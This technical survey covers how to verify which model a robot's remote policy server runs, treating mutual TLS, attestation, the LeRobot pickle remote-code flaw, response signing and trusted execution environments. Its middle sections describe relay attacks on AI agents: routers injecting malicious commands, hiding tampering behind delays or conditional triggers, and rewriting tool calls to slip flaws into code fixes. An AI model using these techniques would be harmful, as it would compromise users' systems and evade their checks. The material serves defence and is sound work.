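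A private certificate authority seems better for a policy server that the operator runs. The robots trust only that authority, so nobody else can issue a certificate they will accept, and the operator can replace the server's key whenever necessary. The operator has to guard the authority's key very carefully.

A robot with a pinned certificate accepts only one key holder, but that key holder can change the model every day. Pinning a certificate therefore doesn't pin the model version, though the two are easy to confuse.

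### Evidence about the robot's software

The provider may also want to know what software the robot is running. For example, it might refuse to send motor actions to an arm whose owner has removed the speed limits. The robot's software also matters for verifying the model's identity, because the robot's client program checks the server's certificate. If somebody has altered the program to skip that check, the robot can't be relied on to report it.

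*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, remote attestation. A small trusted part of the device computes a digest of the installed software and signs it with the device's own key. The server checks the signature and compares the digest with a known good one. The server also supplies a nonce so that an altered robot can't reuse evidence produced before the alteration.

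Attestation shows what software is on the device, but Kiri and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. Their system produces a proof that a particular program ran to completion and gave a particular result. On a microcontroller board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. Their case study was image classification with a camera, so the figure is weak evidence of the overhead for a robot's much larger control software. They also exclude physical tampering with the chip, which is a real possibility for a robot in a public place.

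Attestation also makes updates harder. Every legitimate change to the robot's software changes the digest, so the operator has to add the new digest to the server's list before updating the robots. If the operator forgets, the server will reject the whole fleet.

### What robot software does by default

Common software can lack these protections. One example is LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes LeRobot's policy server and robot client, which may run on separate machines. They communicate through gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs. gRPC supports mutual TLS, but LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1 used neither TLS nor any other authentication for this connection.

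In LeRobot, the robot client also chooses which model the server runs, whereas in openpi whoever starts the server chooses. According to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, the LeRobot server starts without a model. When the client first connects, it sends a policy type and the name or path of a checkpoint, such as lerobot/smolvla_base, and the server loads that checkpoint. The instructions don't describe any reply in which the server reports the name or digest of what it loaded, so the client has to assume it was the checkpoint requested.

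In mutual TLS, the robot also proves its identity to the server. This matters for the model version when clients choose the policy, because a server that doesn't check who they are may let a stranger on the network choose one too.

Hugging Face's example commands and Trossen Robotics' *Async Inference* instructions for its robot arms both use the address 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to reach itself. A server listening on that address does not accept connections from other machines. The risk begins when a user follows the same instructions but runs the server on a separate machine, which is one of the main reasons to use this software. Neither set of instructions shows an option for certificates or passwords.

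### The LeRobot flaw

The missing authentication made another flaw much worse. LeRobot's server and client both used pickle, a Python format for storing data, to read what they received. Pickle data can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, an attacker who can reach either one over the network can run any code on it without logging in. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the severity of the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-25874, at 9.3 out of 10 and gives 0.5.1 as the last affected version.

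This is about the worst case for someone trying to verify a model, because an intruder on the policy server could overwrite the weights or the scaling statistics while the server kept answering as before. An intruder on the robot's side could interfere with its safety limits. Trossen Robotics advises users to start with tight caps on how far each arm may move and to keep an emergency stop within reach. Users pass these caps to the client program, so an attacker running code there could probably remove them, but an emergency stop that physically cuts the power would still work.

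According to The Hacker News, a researcher reported the flaw in December 2025, and the LeRobot team acknowledged it in January. The project's technical lead, Steven Palma, said LeRobot had mainly been a research and prototyping tool, so security in deployment had not been a strong focus. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck, who found the flaw independently, confirmed the attack on version 0.4.3. The flaw was still unfixed when he published the details in April 2026, and the team planned to fix it in version 0.6.0.

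It is unclear whether that happened. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), which announced the new version on 7 July, does not mention the flaw, TLS or authentication, but it refers to hundreds of unlisted bug fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, still listed no fixed version on 16 July. It lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version, but this is weak evidence that 0.6.0 is safe. OSV generates its entry from the official record, MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), which VulnCheck had last updated on 23 June, two weeks before 0.6.0 came out.

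LeRobot needs to replace pickle and also authenticate the connection with mutual TLS. The official record classifies this flaw as unsafe handling of received data, which developers can fix by replacing pickle with a format that holds only data. An attacker could then no longer run code on the robot, but might still be able to send it false actions. Mutual TLS would keep out unauthenticated machines, but if LeRobot kept pickle, one compromised robot could still take over the server.

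The new version of LeRobot also replaces version N1.5 of GR00T, Nvidia's robot model, with N1.7. Hugging Face tells anyone who needs N1.5 to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, the last version known to have the flaw. An operator who follows this advice to keep using a model they have tested also keeps a server that any intruder on the network can take over.

There is less evidence about other policy servers. openpi's example client needs only a host and a port, and the Toyota Research Institute's instructions use an unencrypted address. Li and colleagues, who built FluxVLA, list six problems that remote serving adds: data conversion, network delay, timeouts, health checks, resets and recovery. They don't list authentication, but that doesn't show whether their server requires it by default. Operators should check their server's network settings before connecting a robot.

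Operators can add mutual TLS without waiting for the developers. They can leave the policy server listening on 127.0.0.1 and run a separate program called a proxy on the same machine. The proxy accepts connections only from robots with a valid certificate, decrypts their requests and hands them to the policy server. A second proxy on the robot does the same for the client. Unencrypted data then never leaves either machine. This keeps strangers from reaching a server with the LeRobot flaw but doesn't remove the flaw.

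### What a valid certificate leaves open

Suppose the example arm has private keys in hardware, a private certificate authority, and a mutual TLS connection to its policy server. An attacker who controls the building's router can then delay or block the arm's chunks but can't change them. The other four causes of a wrong source remain. A relay legitimately ends the encrypted connection, so the handshake identifies only the relay. After an update, a routing error, or a change to the weights, the server still has the same private key and passes the same handshake.

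TLS also gives the operator little evidence, after an accident, of what the server sent. The robot and the server hold the same session keys, so either could have produced the authentication code attached to any message. A saved chunk with a valid code therefore doesn't prove to an investigator that the server sent it. Nagaraja and colleagues note that the cloud provider in their model gives no cryptographic proof of which answer it generated.

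An operator could try to identify the model version by giving each version its own key and a certificate with a name such as "mug-grasp-v7". This would catch some mistakes, such as a robot connecting to the machine that runs version 6. But the name is only a claim by the people who issued the certificate and installed the key. If a technician loads version 8 on the machine that holds the key for version 7, the handshake still succeeds and the robot receives actions from version 8. To prevent this, the hardware would have to release the key only after measuring the software and confirming that it is the approved version.

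## Signing each response so that changes in transit can be detected

When a robot reaches a model through a relay, TLS protects the connection on each side of the relay but not the data inside it. The relay's software can change a response after decrypting it and before encrypting it again, and both connections will still pass every TLS check.

Relays are common in language-model services, where they are usually called routers or gateways. They let a customer use many providers' models through one account, often at a lower price. Some relays buy access from other relays. A blog post, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), describes a possible chain from a reseller to a larger reseller, then to a well-known router, then to the company running the model. The customer chooses only the first service and cannot see the others. A single dishonest service in the chain can corrupt the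 response, and the honest ones cannot detect it.

A digital signature can protect a response along its whole path to the robot if the provider signs the response before any relay receives it. Relays can still read and forward the response, but the robot will detect any change they make to a signed part.

### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often relays abuse their access to traffic. They bought access to 28 routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every command that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also sent decoy Amazon cloud credentials through the routers to see whether anyone would use them.

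Nine routers, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into the responses. Seventeen routers used the planted credentials, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had exposed.

About 2% of the routers therefore altered commands, but this is a poor estimate of the rate among relays in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded services for large companies. The agents wrote software and did not control robots. A factory that uses a relay under contract with a known company probably runs a lower risk, though the study has no data on this.

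Two of the nine routers hid their tampering. One did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The example arm sends a request every second, so even a short test would get past that point. The other router injected code only into projects in two programming languages, and only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A trigger like the second one would be much harder to find on a robot. A relay that altered chunks only when a person appeared in the camera image could pass weeks of testing in an empty work cell.

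Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic began to flow through them. The decoys exposed 440 coding sessions, and in 401 of these the agent was running commands without human approval. A robot that runs a VLA also nearly always acts without human approval, since nobody can approve a new action chunk every second.

The customer can screen responses without the provider's help. In the researchers' synthetic tests, a filter that allowed only approved websites and software packages blocked every injected command, but an attacker who knew the rules got past it every time. A robot's speed and force limits have the same weakness, because they can stop a violent swing but not an arm that gently picks up the wrong bottle.

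### AEX

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signed record to the responses of existing language-model services. Most of these services use JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. The same data can be written in several ways in JSON. For example, {"joint": 1, "angle": 0.40} and {"angle":0.4,"joint":1} mean the same thing but have unrelated digests. An honest relay can cause such differences by reading a message and writing it out again.

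AEX therefore canonicalises the JSON, which means rewriting it in one standard form with a fixed field order, spacing and spelling of numbers. An exchange then works as follows:

1. The client adds a nonce to its request and states which fields the signature must cover. It can choose the whole request or only some fields.
2. The server canonicalises the chosen fields together with the nonce and computes their digest, called the request commitment.
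3. The server runs the model, canonicalises the response and computes a second digest, the output commitment.
4. The server signs a record containing both commitments and attaches it to the response.
5. The client computes both digests itself, from the request it sent and the response it received. It compares them with the signed ones, checks the signature, and checks that it trusts the signer.

The request commitment protects against a relay that changes the robot's request. Suppose the robot asks for a plan to put the mug on the shelf, and the relay changes "shelf" to "floor". The provider honestly answers the altered request and signs its answer. The robot sees that the commitment doesn't match the request it sent, and rejects the plan.

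Some relays change messages for legitimate reasons, such as adding standard safety instructions. AEX allows a trusted relay to sign a receipt containing digests of the message before and after the change. This could help when an edge server turns a cloud model's plan into robot commands. The cloud provider's signature covers only the plan, so the edge server would sign the commands along with a receipt that links them to the plan. The receipt identifies the server that converted the plan but doesn't prove that the conversion is correct.

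Language models often send a long response in pieces, as they generate it. Separate signatures would reveal a changed piece, but a relay might still drop a piece or swap two of them. AEX prevents this with a hash chain, in which each digest depends on the one before. Leaving out the separators between the parts, the formulas are:

Hᵢ = SHA-256(chunk label ‖ i ‖ Cᵢ)

chain₀ = SHA-256(stream label ‖ r ‖ e)

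chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

The sign ‖ means joining data end to end. Cᵢ is the canonical form of piece i, and r is the request commitment. The commitment to the request after any approved changes is e, which equals r if there were none. The two labels are fixed strings that prevent a digest made for one purpose from being used for another. After the last piece, the server signs the final value of the chain.

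In a response with three pieces, chain₁ depends on the request and the first piece, chain₂ also depends on the second, and chain₃ also depends on the third. If a relay swaps the first two pieces, the client computes a different chain₁, and every later value differs too. If the relay drops the third piece, the last value the client computes is chain₂, which does not match the signed chain₃.

In Guan's prototype, a complete exchange took 2.3 milliseconds, including 0.5 for verification. The test used a simulator instead of a real model and ran on one computer, so it shows that the cryptography takes little time but not how the scheme performs across real networks and providers. AEX covers only JSON, so a policy server that sends its actions as a binary array would need an adapted version.

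A relay can also delete the signed record. This is a downgrade attack, because it makes a protected response look like one from a server that doesn't support signatures. An AEX client can mark the signature as required, which requires the server to return an error if it cannot sign. But the relay could remove that mark from the request, so the client must also reject any unsigned response.

### sign-c

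Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this rule into a scheme called sign-c in *Rewriting the Response Path*. They designed it for software agents, which receive from a model both text for a person to read and structured commands, called tool calls, that the agent executes. An attacker who wants to control the agent only has to change the tool calls.

The researchers first tested such an attack with five models. After a model answered, their relay rewrote one field that the agent would execute. The relay could also send the altered response back to the same model to reword the surrounding text, so that the style would not reveal the change.

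In one test, the models fixed bugs in Django, a widely used web framework, while the relay slipped a security flaw into each fix. A hidden security check failed in 69.0% of the attacked runs, compared with 10.5% of runs without the attack. About half of the altered fixes still passed the public tests that a developer would look at. On a larger set of programming problems called APPS, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests had weakened security. Similarly, a robot test that only checks whether the mug ends up on the shelf will miss an arm that passes too close to someone's face.

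The attack also redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks on a benchmark of other kinds of work. As with the robot vacuum, the models' safety training could not prevent this. None of these tests involved a robot.

To stop the attack, sign-c adds one program beside the model, called the gateway, and another beside the agent, called the shim. The gateway signs a short record:

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

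Here s identifies the session, t identifies the turn within it, q is the request, and c contains the tool calls. H computes a digest, and κ reduces the data to a standard form that keeps only what affects execution. For a response, κ keeps the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. The shim computes its own record from the request it sent and the response it received. It passes the tool calls to the agent only if the records match and the signature is valid. Because s and t are part of the record, the shim also rejects a response replayed from an earlier turn.

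Because sign-c doesn't sign ordinary text, relays can reformat that text without causing a rejection. When the researchers signed the exact bytes of whole responses, harmless changes such as a new field order caused rejections. But with sign-c, a relay can also change what a person reads without invalidating the signature, so it would be a poor choice for an inspection service like AIVI-Learning, where staff act on a written gauge reading.

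To prevent downgrades, the shim stores the provider's public key and a rule that this provider signs every response. It gets both directly from the provider's website or from a signed installer, because a relay could alter anything sent through it. The shim then rejects any response whose signature is missing, forged, or made with another provider's key. The relay can still refuse to forward messages, but the customer will notice that.

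In the coding tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered responses, and in a separate test of agents it accepted all 694 genuine responses. The researchers did not test relays that reassemble streams or translate between providers' formats, where false rejections seem more likely. They ran the signing gateway themselves, so the results show what would happen if a provider took part.

The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call. Luo and colleagues give this as 0.0167% of the response time, but the percentage is so small partly because the model took 17.8 seconds to respond. Pohland and colleagues' cloud GPU generated an action chunk in 60 milliseconds, so the same delay would add about 5%. That would still be easily fast enough for an arm that needs one chunk a second.

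### HTTP Message Signatures

HTTP Message Signatures has been a general standard for signing web messages since 2024. The sender chooses which parts of a message to sign, such as certain headers (the lines of information that precede the content). To protect the content, the sender puts a digest of it in a header and signs that header.

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, explains that streamed responses are awkward to sign because the server sends the headers before the model has generated the content, so the headers cannot contain the content's digest. HTTP allows extra headers at the end of a message, but much of the software that would have to check the signature cannot reliably read them.

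Luo and colleagues raise two other objections. If a relay reformats the JSON, the digest changes and the client rejects a genuine response. The standard alone also doesn't stop a relay from removing the signature, though an operator could configure the robot to require one.

| | HTTP Message Signatures | AEX | sign-c |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server signs | chosen headers, which can include a digest of the content | chosen parts of the request and the whole response | the request and the tool calls |
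| Relay reorders JSON fields | signature fails if it covers the content | signature stays valid | signature stays valid |
| Relay changes the text for the reader | signature fails if it covers the content | signature fails | signature stays valid |
| Relay removes the signature | depends on the client's rules | client can require a signature | client rejects the response |
| Response arrives as a stream | awkward | hash chain | reassembly by a relay not tested |

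HTTP Message Signatures would probably be good enough for a robot that receives each chunk as one complete HTTP response, through a relay that forwards the content unchanged. But some policy servers, including the Toyota Research Institute's, use a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for many messages. These messages have no HTTP headers of their own, so each message has to contain its own signature.

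### What a signed action chunk would contain

The schemes so far are all designed for language-model services. The following untested design illustrates how they could be adapted to the example arm. The arm sends its images, joint angles and instruction, along with its identity, a sequence number and a nonce. The policy server runs the model, converts the outputs to joint angles and signs all the fields below with one signature.

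| Signed field | In the example | What the arm can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 350 numbers in a fixed order | a relay changes a shoulder angle from 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Units | angles in radians | a relay relabels the angles as velocities |
| Robot identity | arm 17 | a relay delivers a chunk meant for arm 18, whose table is lower |
| Observation digest | digest of the images, joint angles and instruction | a relay sends the server an old image of an empty table |
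| Nonce | random value from this request | a relay replays Monday's chunk on Tuesday |
| Sequence number | request 1,204 | a relay swaps two chunks or drops one |
| Expiry | one second after the camera took the images | a relay holds a chunk back until the scene has changed |
| Version | digest of the weights, scaling statistics and settings | a relay changes the stated version, or the server reports an unapproved one |

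One signature has to cover all the fields in a response. If the server signed each field separately, a relay could combine the actions from one response with the nonce from another, and both signatures would still be valid.

The server should also sign the actions after scaling them. Suppose it signed the model's raw output of 1.5 for the shoulder and a later program did the scaling. If that program used the wrong robot's statistics, it would produce 1.30 radians instead of 0.40, and the signature on the raw output would still be valid. If the scaling has to happen on the arm, the arm should compare its statistics with those in the approved version.

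The arm checks the observation digest by comparing the server's value with one it computed before sending the images. If a relay compresses the images to save bandwidth, the two values won't match and the arm will reject the response. This is inconvenient, but compression also changes the model's input, so the operator may well want to know about it.

The arm must delete each nonce after accepting one response. Otherwise a relay could deliver the same chunk twice before it expires. If the chunk contained absolute joint angles, the arm would try to repeat a movement it had just made. If it contained relative actions, such as "10 centimetres forward", the arm would end up 10 centimetres too far forward.

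The arm has little need for the expiry field, because it records when it sent each nonce and can enforce an age limit with its own clock. The field is more useful to a separate safety controller, which may receive the chunk but not the request. The server should calculate the expiry from the time the arm attached to its images, since the two machines' clocks may differ.

Canonicalisation is unnecessary if the server sends the actions as a binary array and no relay needs to reformat it. The server can sign the 1,400 bytes exactly as it sends them. If a relay converts the numbers to text and rounds them, signature verification will fail, which is the right result because the arm would otherwise execute numbers the server didn't send.

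The arm treats a chunk with a missing or invalid signature as if it had never arrived, so a relay or a fault in the signing software can still stop the arm. Luo and colleagues had no false rejections in 694 responses, but by the usual statistical rule this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an arm that requests a chunk every second would reject over 100 of the 28,800 good chunks it receives in an eight-hour shift. In practice, false rejections would more likely come from particular formats than from chance, so an operator could find many of the faults in a long trial without an attacker.

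### When the signature comes last

A signature over a complete stream can only come at the end. This is usually acceptable for a chat service, because the software can withdraw a paragraph that fails the check. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) let the client use the early parts of a stream provisionally and confirm them once the final signature arrives.

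Provisional use is dangerous when the output moves a robot. A server might stream the arm's 50 actions one at a time, at the speed the arm executes them. If a relay alters the first action, the arm executes it almost a second before the final signature reveals the change, and may hit something in that time.

AEX partly solves this with checkpoints, which are signatures on everything sent so far. With a checkpoint after every 10 actions, the arm could hold the first 10 for 0.2 seconds, verify them, and execute them while the next 10 arrived. It would never execute an unverified action, but each action would rely on images 0.2 seconds older. Luo and colleagues measured 0.057 milliseconds per signature, so even 50 signatures would take only about 3 milliseconds. However, AEX does not allow checkpoints if a relay has changed the stream, even with permission, so a robot behind such a relay has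 to wait for the whole response.

Flores adds a signature at the start of the stream that covers the provider, the model name and the request, but not the content. If the signed model name is for an unapproved version, the robot can refuse the response before receiving any actions. The robot would still not detect an altered action until it checked the final signature.

Many VLAs avoid the problem because they refine all the actions of a chunk together. The server has the complete chunk before it sends anything, so it can send the chunk and its signature together. The robot then only has to finish checking the signature before the arm starts to move, and fitting this check into continuous motion is part of the robot's control design. Streaming is more of a concern with remote planners that write out a long plan step by step. A robot that starts the first step before the plan is complete may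 already be holding the wrong object when the signature check fails.

### Whether providers sign their responses

No major provider appears to sign its responses yet. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which its author rewrote from the full paper on 2 October, still describes provider signatures as a future measure. Flores's August proposal has no official standing. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

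The open-source package *llm_sign* can already check signatures on responses in OpenAI's format. According to its documentation, not every service signs its responses, and the package includes a mode that accepts both signed and unsigned ones. A robot should not use that mode for motor actions, because a relay could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

Incentives may be a bigger obstacle than the technology, since signing takes a few milliseconds at most. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to benefit users, routers and providers alike. With signatures, the provider does the work, but customers get most of the protection, along with evidence they could use against the provider in a dispute. But signatures would also help a provider show that a harmful response came from a relay rather than its own model.

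Until providers sign their responses, a customer who cannot avoid a relay might choose one that runs inside a trusted execution environment. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach, which needs nothing new from the provider. Operators who run their own policy servers control both ends of the connection, so they can add signatures to the server and signature checks to the robot themselves.

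### A signature identifies the signer

Guan states that AEX does not prove "exact model weights or hardware configuration". It also can't rule out a hidden system prompt. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that this signer linked this response to this request. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume in *VeriRouter* that providers are honest. Their provider signatures take 3.84 milliseconds on average.

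Even with an honest provider, the signature must cover the model's name to reveal a substitution. If a relay sends the request to a different provider, the response is signed with the wrong key and the robot rejects it. But a relay could also choose a cheaper model from the same provider, which may use the same key for both. AEX signs the whole response, including the model name if there is one. Flores requires a model name and recommends that each name refer to one fixed set of weights. As published, sign-c is the weakest of the three designs for verifying a version because the signed part of the response leaves out identity fields. The provider would need a separate key for each model or would have to check the model name in the signed request.

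The choice of signing machine also matters. If a gateway in front of many model servers signs a version copied from the request, the signature reveals routing errors no better than an unsigned version field would. A policy server that computes the version digest from the files it has loaded gives better information, though the robot still has to trust the software that computes the digest.

A saved signed chunk gives investigators a record of what the server released under its key and which version it reported running, which TLS cannot provide. Flores points out that a provider can easily deny making a false claim if it was unsigned, but a signed claim leaves the customer with lasting evidence. This evidence is weaker if someone may have stolen the key, because a thief can put any date on a signature.

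The signing key, like a TLS certificate, stays valid if an intruder overwrites the model's weights. The arm will therefore execute the altered model's actions as long as the signing software still reports the approved version.

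## How a trusted execution environment can show which weights are running

A policy server's administrators normally control both its signing key and its model, so they can replace the model and keep the key. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor where software runs in isolation, removes part of that control. The processor encrypts the software's memory so that even an administrator who controls the rest of the machine cannot read or change it. The processor also records which software it loaded there and can send this record to a robot.

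### What an attestation proves

When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software and settings it loads. This digest is called the measurement. A robot can then ask the server for an attestation, much as a server can ask a robot for one. The robot sends a nonce, and the hardware signs it together with the measurement. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation σ as:

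σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The robot checks the signature and the nonce and compares the measurement with its list of approved values. Suppose the example arm's engineers approved a server whose measurement begins with 7c1e. If the provider installs a different server program, the hardware will report a different measurement, such as one beginning with b904, and the arm will not use that server. The provider cannot sign the 7c1e measurement for the new program because the signing key never leaves the processor.

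An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, as Xie and colleagues point out. A policy server with LeRobot's pickle flaw would still produce a valid attestation. An intruder who used the flaw to run code inside the TEE could change the weights in memory or sign false chunks. The measurement would stay the same because the hardware took it at startup. The operator therefore needs a separate reason to trust the measured program, such as an audit of its source code.

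### From the processor to the serving software

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CORDE that includes most of the links between a processor and a model. CORDE is designed to protect users' private data and record whatever leaves the server. It ran the language model Qwen3-32B on a cloud machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Nobody has tested it with a robot, but a policy server would need the same links.

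The chain begins with the hardware key. The processor's maker, such as Intel or AMD, certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Without this certificate, the provider could write a program that imitates a TEE on an ordinary computer and reports any measurement.

CORDE's TEE holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The attestation covers the image this machine starts from. If the robot checked only that the processor was genuine, the provider could start a virtual machine that lets administrators log in and replace files.

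A TEE in the main processor does not automatically protect the GPU, which does most of the model's calculations. The H100 has its own protected mode and attestation. In CORDE, a program inside the virtual machine checks both before the serving software, vLLM, can start. Without this check, the machine's owner might alter the weights on their way to the GPU, or attach a device that computes something else. The robot does not have to check the GPU's attestation itself, because the program that checks it is part of the measured software.

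The serving software is packaged in containers, each holding a program and the files it needs. CORDE's attestation also covers each container's digest, its startup command and the folders it can access. If the attestation covered only the virtual machine, the provider could run any container inside an approved machine. Changing a single argument in the startup command could also point an approved server program at a different model.

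### Weights that arrive after the measurement

Even with all of these links in place, the robot may be unable to verify which weights are running. Weights are large and change more often than the serving code, so a server usually downloads them after it starts. If the measured program loads whatever weights are at a given address, its measurement will be the same for version 7 and version 8.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this problem in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. Operators can check the signatures on container images before anything starts, but KServe usually downloads the weights later, from an address whose contents can change, and doesn't verify them. KServe can also deliver a model packaged as a container image, which has its own digest, but most models are still separate files. Kliukovkin wrote part of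 the code for delivering models as container images.

CORDE includes the model's revision and the digest of each model file in its measured container image. At startup, a loader program computes the digests of the downloaded weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbers for the model). It lets vLLM load the model only if they all match the digests in the image. To serve different weights, the provider would have to change those digests, which would change the container's digest and therefore the attestation. The robot can detect the new version without receiving a digest of the weights.

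Shiina and colleagues mention this check only briefly, in an appendix. They tested the records of disclosed data but report no attempt to start the server with altered weights.

Duddu and He's system, the trusted model environment (TME), reports the digest instead of enforcing it. They designed TME so that several parties can have a language model process their private data. At startup it computes one digest, h, over all the model's weights. It then signs a statement, which in slightly simplified form is:

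σ_M = Sign("model", h, nonce)

The verifier compares h with the expected digest. A TME server with the wrong weights still starts normally and signs an accurate statement about them, so the protection depends on the robot making the comparison.

| | CORDE | TME |
|---|---|---|
| Where the expected digest is | in the server's measured container | with the verifier |
| Wrong weights | the server does not load the model | the server runs and reports their digest |
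| What the robot compares | the measurement | the measurement and the weights digest |
| New weights, same serving code | new measurement | same measurement, new weights digest |
| New serving code, same weights | new measurement | new measurement, same weights digest |

For a robot, TME's approach seems more informative. When a provider installs a security fix, CORDE's measurement changes, and the robot cannot tell whether the weights changed too. With TME, the operator would see that the weights had not changed. The operator may still want to run tests, because new serving code can also affect the robot's actions. A provider could combine the two approaches by having the loader both enforce the digest and report it.

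In either design, the server must run exactly the data it checked. Shiina and colleagues note that a TEE does not protect data on disk. If the loader checks the weights on the provider's disk and vLLM then reads the file again, a dishonest provider could swap the file between the two reads. The loader can prevent this by copying the weights into protected memory, computing the digest from that copy, and passing the same copy to vLLM.

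Kliukovkin describes a similar gap in a proposed check for KServe. The check would run once, before the model server starts, and another program with access to the same files could change them afterwards. If the model server alone crashed and restarted, it would reload the files without a new check.

TME computes the digest once, at startup, and signs it again for each new nonce. A fresh nonce therefore shows that the signature is recent, but the digest may be several weeks old. The robot relies on the TEE to keep outsiders away from the weights between startup and signing, and on the serving software not to change them.

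### Connecting the arm to the measured server

If the example arm receives a valid attestation for a server running version 7, it must still verify that its action chunks come from that server. A dishonest provider could keep one machine running version 7 to answer attestation requests and generate the actions on a cheaper machine.

To prevent this, the server creates its response-signing key inside the TEE and includes the public key in the attestation. The private key never leaves protected memory, so the cheaper machine cannot sign with it. In TME, the hardware attests the key once and each result is then signed with it, because a hardware attestation for every response would be slower.

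TME's signature on a result also connects that result to the model. The signature covers a digest of four items: the system prompt, the signed commitment to the input, the signed statement about the weights, and the output. For the arm, these would be the fixed prompt, the images and joint angles, version 7's digest, and the 350 numbers. If somebody paired those numbers with another version's digest, the signature would not match.

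The attestation also needs to cover the key that the server uses for the encrypted connection. Attested TLS adds this to ordinary TLS, in which the robot checks a certificate for the server's name. Without attested TLS, an impostor with such a certificate could pass on a genuine attestation from the real server while decrypting the robot's traffic. The robot could still detect any changes to the actions from the signatures on the chunks, but the impostor would see the camera images.

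Finally, the robot's checking software needs the hardware makers' certificates and a list of approved measurements and digests. The robot must not accept this list from the server it is checking, since a dishonest server could add itself. In Wang and Tian's system, the relay's operator publishes a signed list of available software and each client keeps its own list of what it will accept, so the operator can withdraw a version but cannot make a client trust a new one.

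If a robot's software cannot check attestations, a separate key service could check them instead. CORDE's log service does this, releasing the key to stored conversations only to a server with the right measurement. An operator could protect the private key for a certificate named "mug-grasp-v7" in the same way. If the measurement also covers the weights, as CORDE's does, a technician could no longer use that key with version 8. The robot would need to make only an ordinary TLS check, but it would have to trust the key service.

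### Action scaling, prompts and other settings

A matching weights digest would not have revealed the problem in Tai's simulated replays, where the same weights with another dataset's scaling statistics nearly always failed. Neither CORDE nor TME scales actions, because both run language models. A policy server would have to cover the following parts as well:

| Part of the version | Why a digest of the main weights can miss it | Where the server can include it |
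|---|---|---|
| Adapter | extra weights, often in a separate file | in the same digest as the main weights |
| Action scaling | statistics in a separate file | in the loader's list of file digests |
| Image preprocessing | program code and a configuration file | in the container and the list of file digests |
| Numerical precision | the server can compress weights after checking them | in the measured startup command |
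| System prompt | can change without a restart | in each signed response |
| Sampling settings | the client or the server may choose them | in the startup command or each signed response |

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that specialises a model for a task. Two robots can share a base model and use different adapters, so a digest of the base model would be the same for both. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and the connection between them. TME hashes the base model and its adapter together. If a policy server chooses an adapter for each request, the signed response has to identify that adapter.

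TME also shows how to handle steps that come after the model. In TME, a second model checks each answer for private information, and a further step rewrites the answer if necessary. TME signs a separate statement for each step, because a statement about the first answer would not cover the rewritten text. Action scaling also changes the model's output, which is another reason to sign the joint angles after scaling.

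Even with all this fixed, other customers' requests can change the numbers slightly, because a server often processes several requests together and which ones are grouped can affect rounding. Shiina and colleagues turned on a vLLM setting that prevents this. An operator who wants repeatable results from a shared policy server needs to know whether such a setting is on, and the measured startup configuration is a good place to record it.

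A server can combine the digests of many files into one using a Merkle tree. Suppose W, A, S and P are the digests of the weights, adapter, scaling statistics and system prompt, and H is the digest formula. The server computes:

version digest = H(H(W ‖ A) ‖ H(S ‖ P))

A change to any of the four files changes the result. If only the scaling statistics change, the server recomputes S and the two digests above it without reading the weights again. Spoczynski and Melara use such trees to avoid hashing a whole model after each small update.

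### Where the approved digests come from

Duddu and He assume that the verifier already has the expected digest, and Shiina and colleagues leave the trustworthy publication of measurements out of scope. An operator needs a trustworthy way to get these reference values before either system is useful. If the provider's website supplies both the model and its digest, an intruder who controls the website can replace both.

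An operator who has a trusted copy of the weights can compute the digest from it. Otherwise, the model's developer can publish a signed manifest that lists the digest of every file in the model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has defined a format for such manifests. According to Kliukovkin, Nvidia already signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, but the servers that download models rarely enforce the signatures. Kliukovkin's proposal would make KServe enforce them, but the project was still reviewing it when the paper appeared.

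As with signed responses, the server has to treat a missing signature like a wrong one, since an intruder could delete the manifest. Kliukovkin's proposal includes a mode that only warns about failures, for use while an operator is introducing signatures. This mode provides no protection, since the server still runs an altered model.

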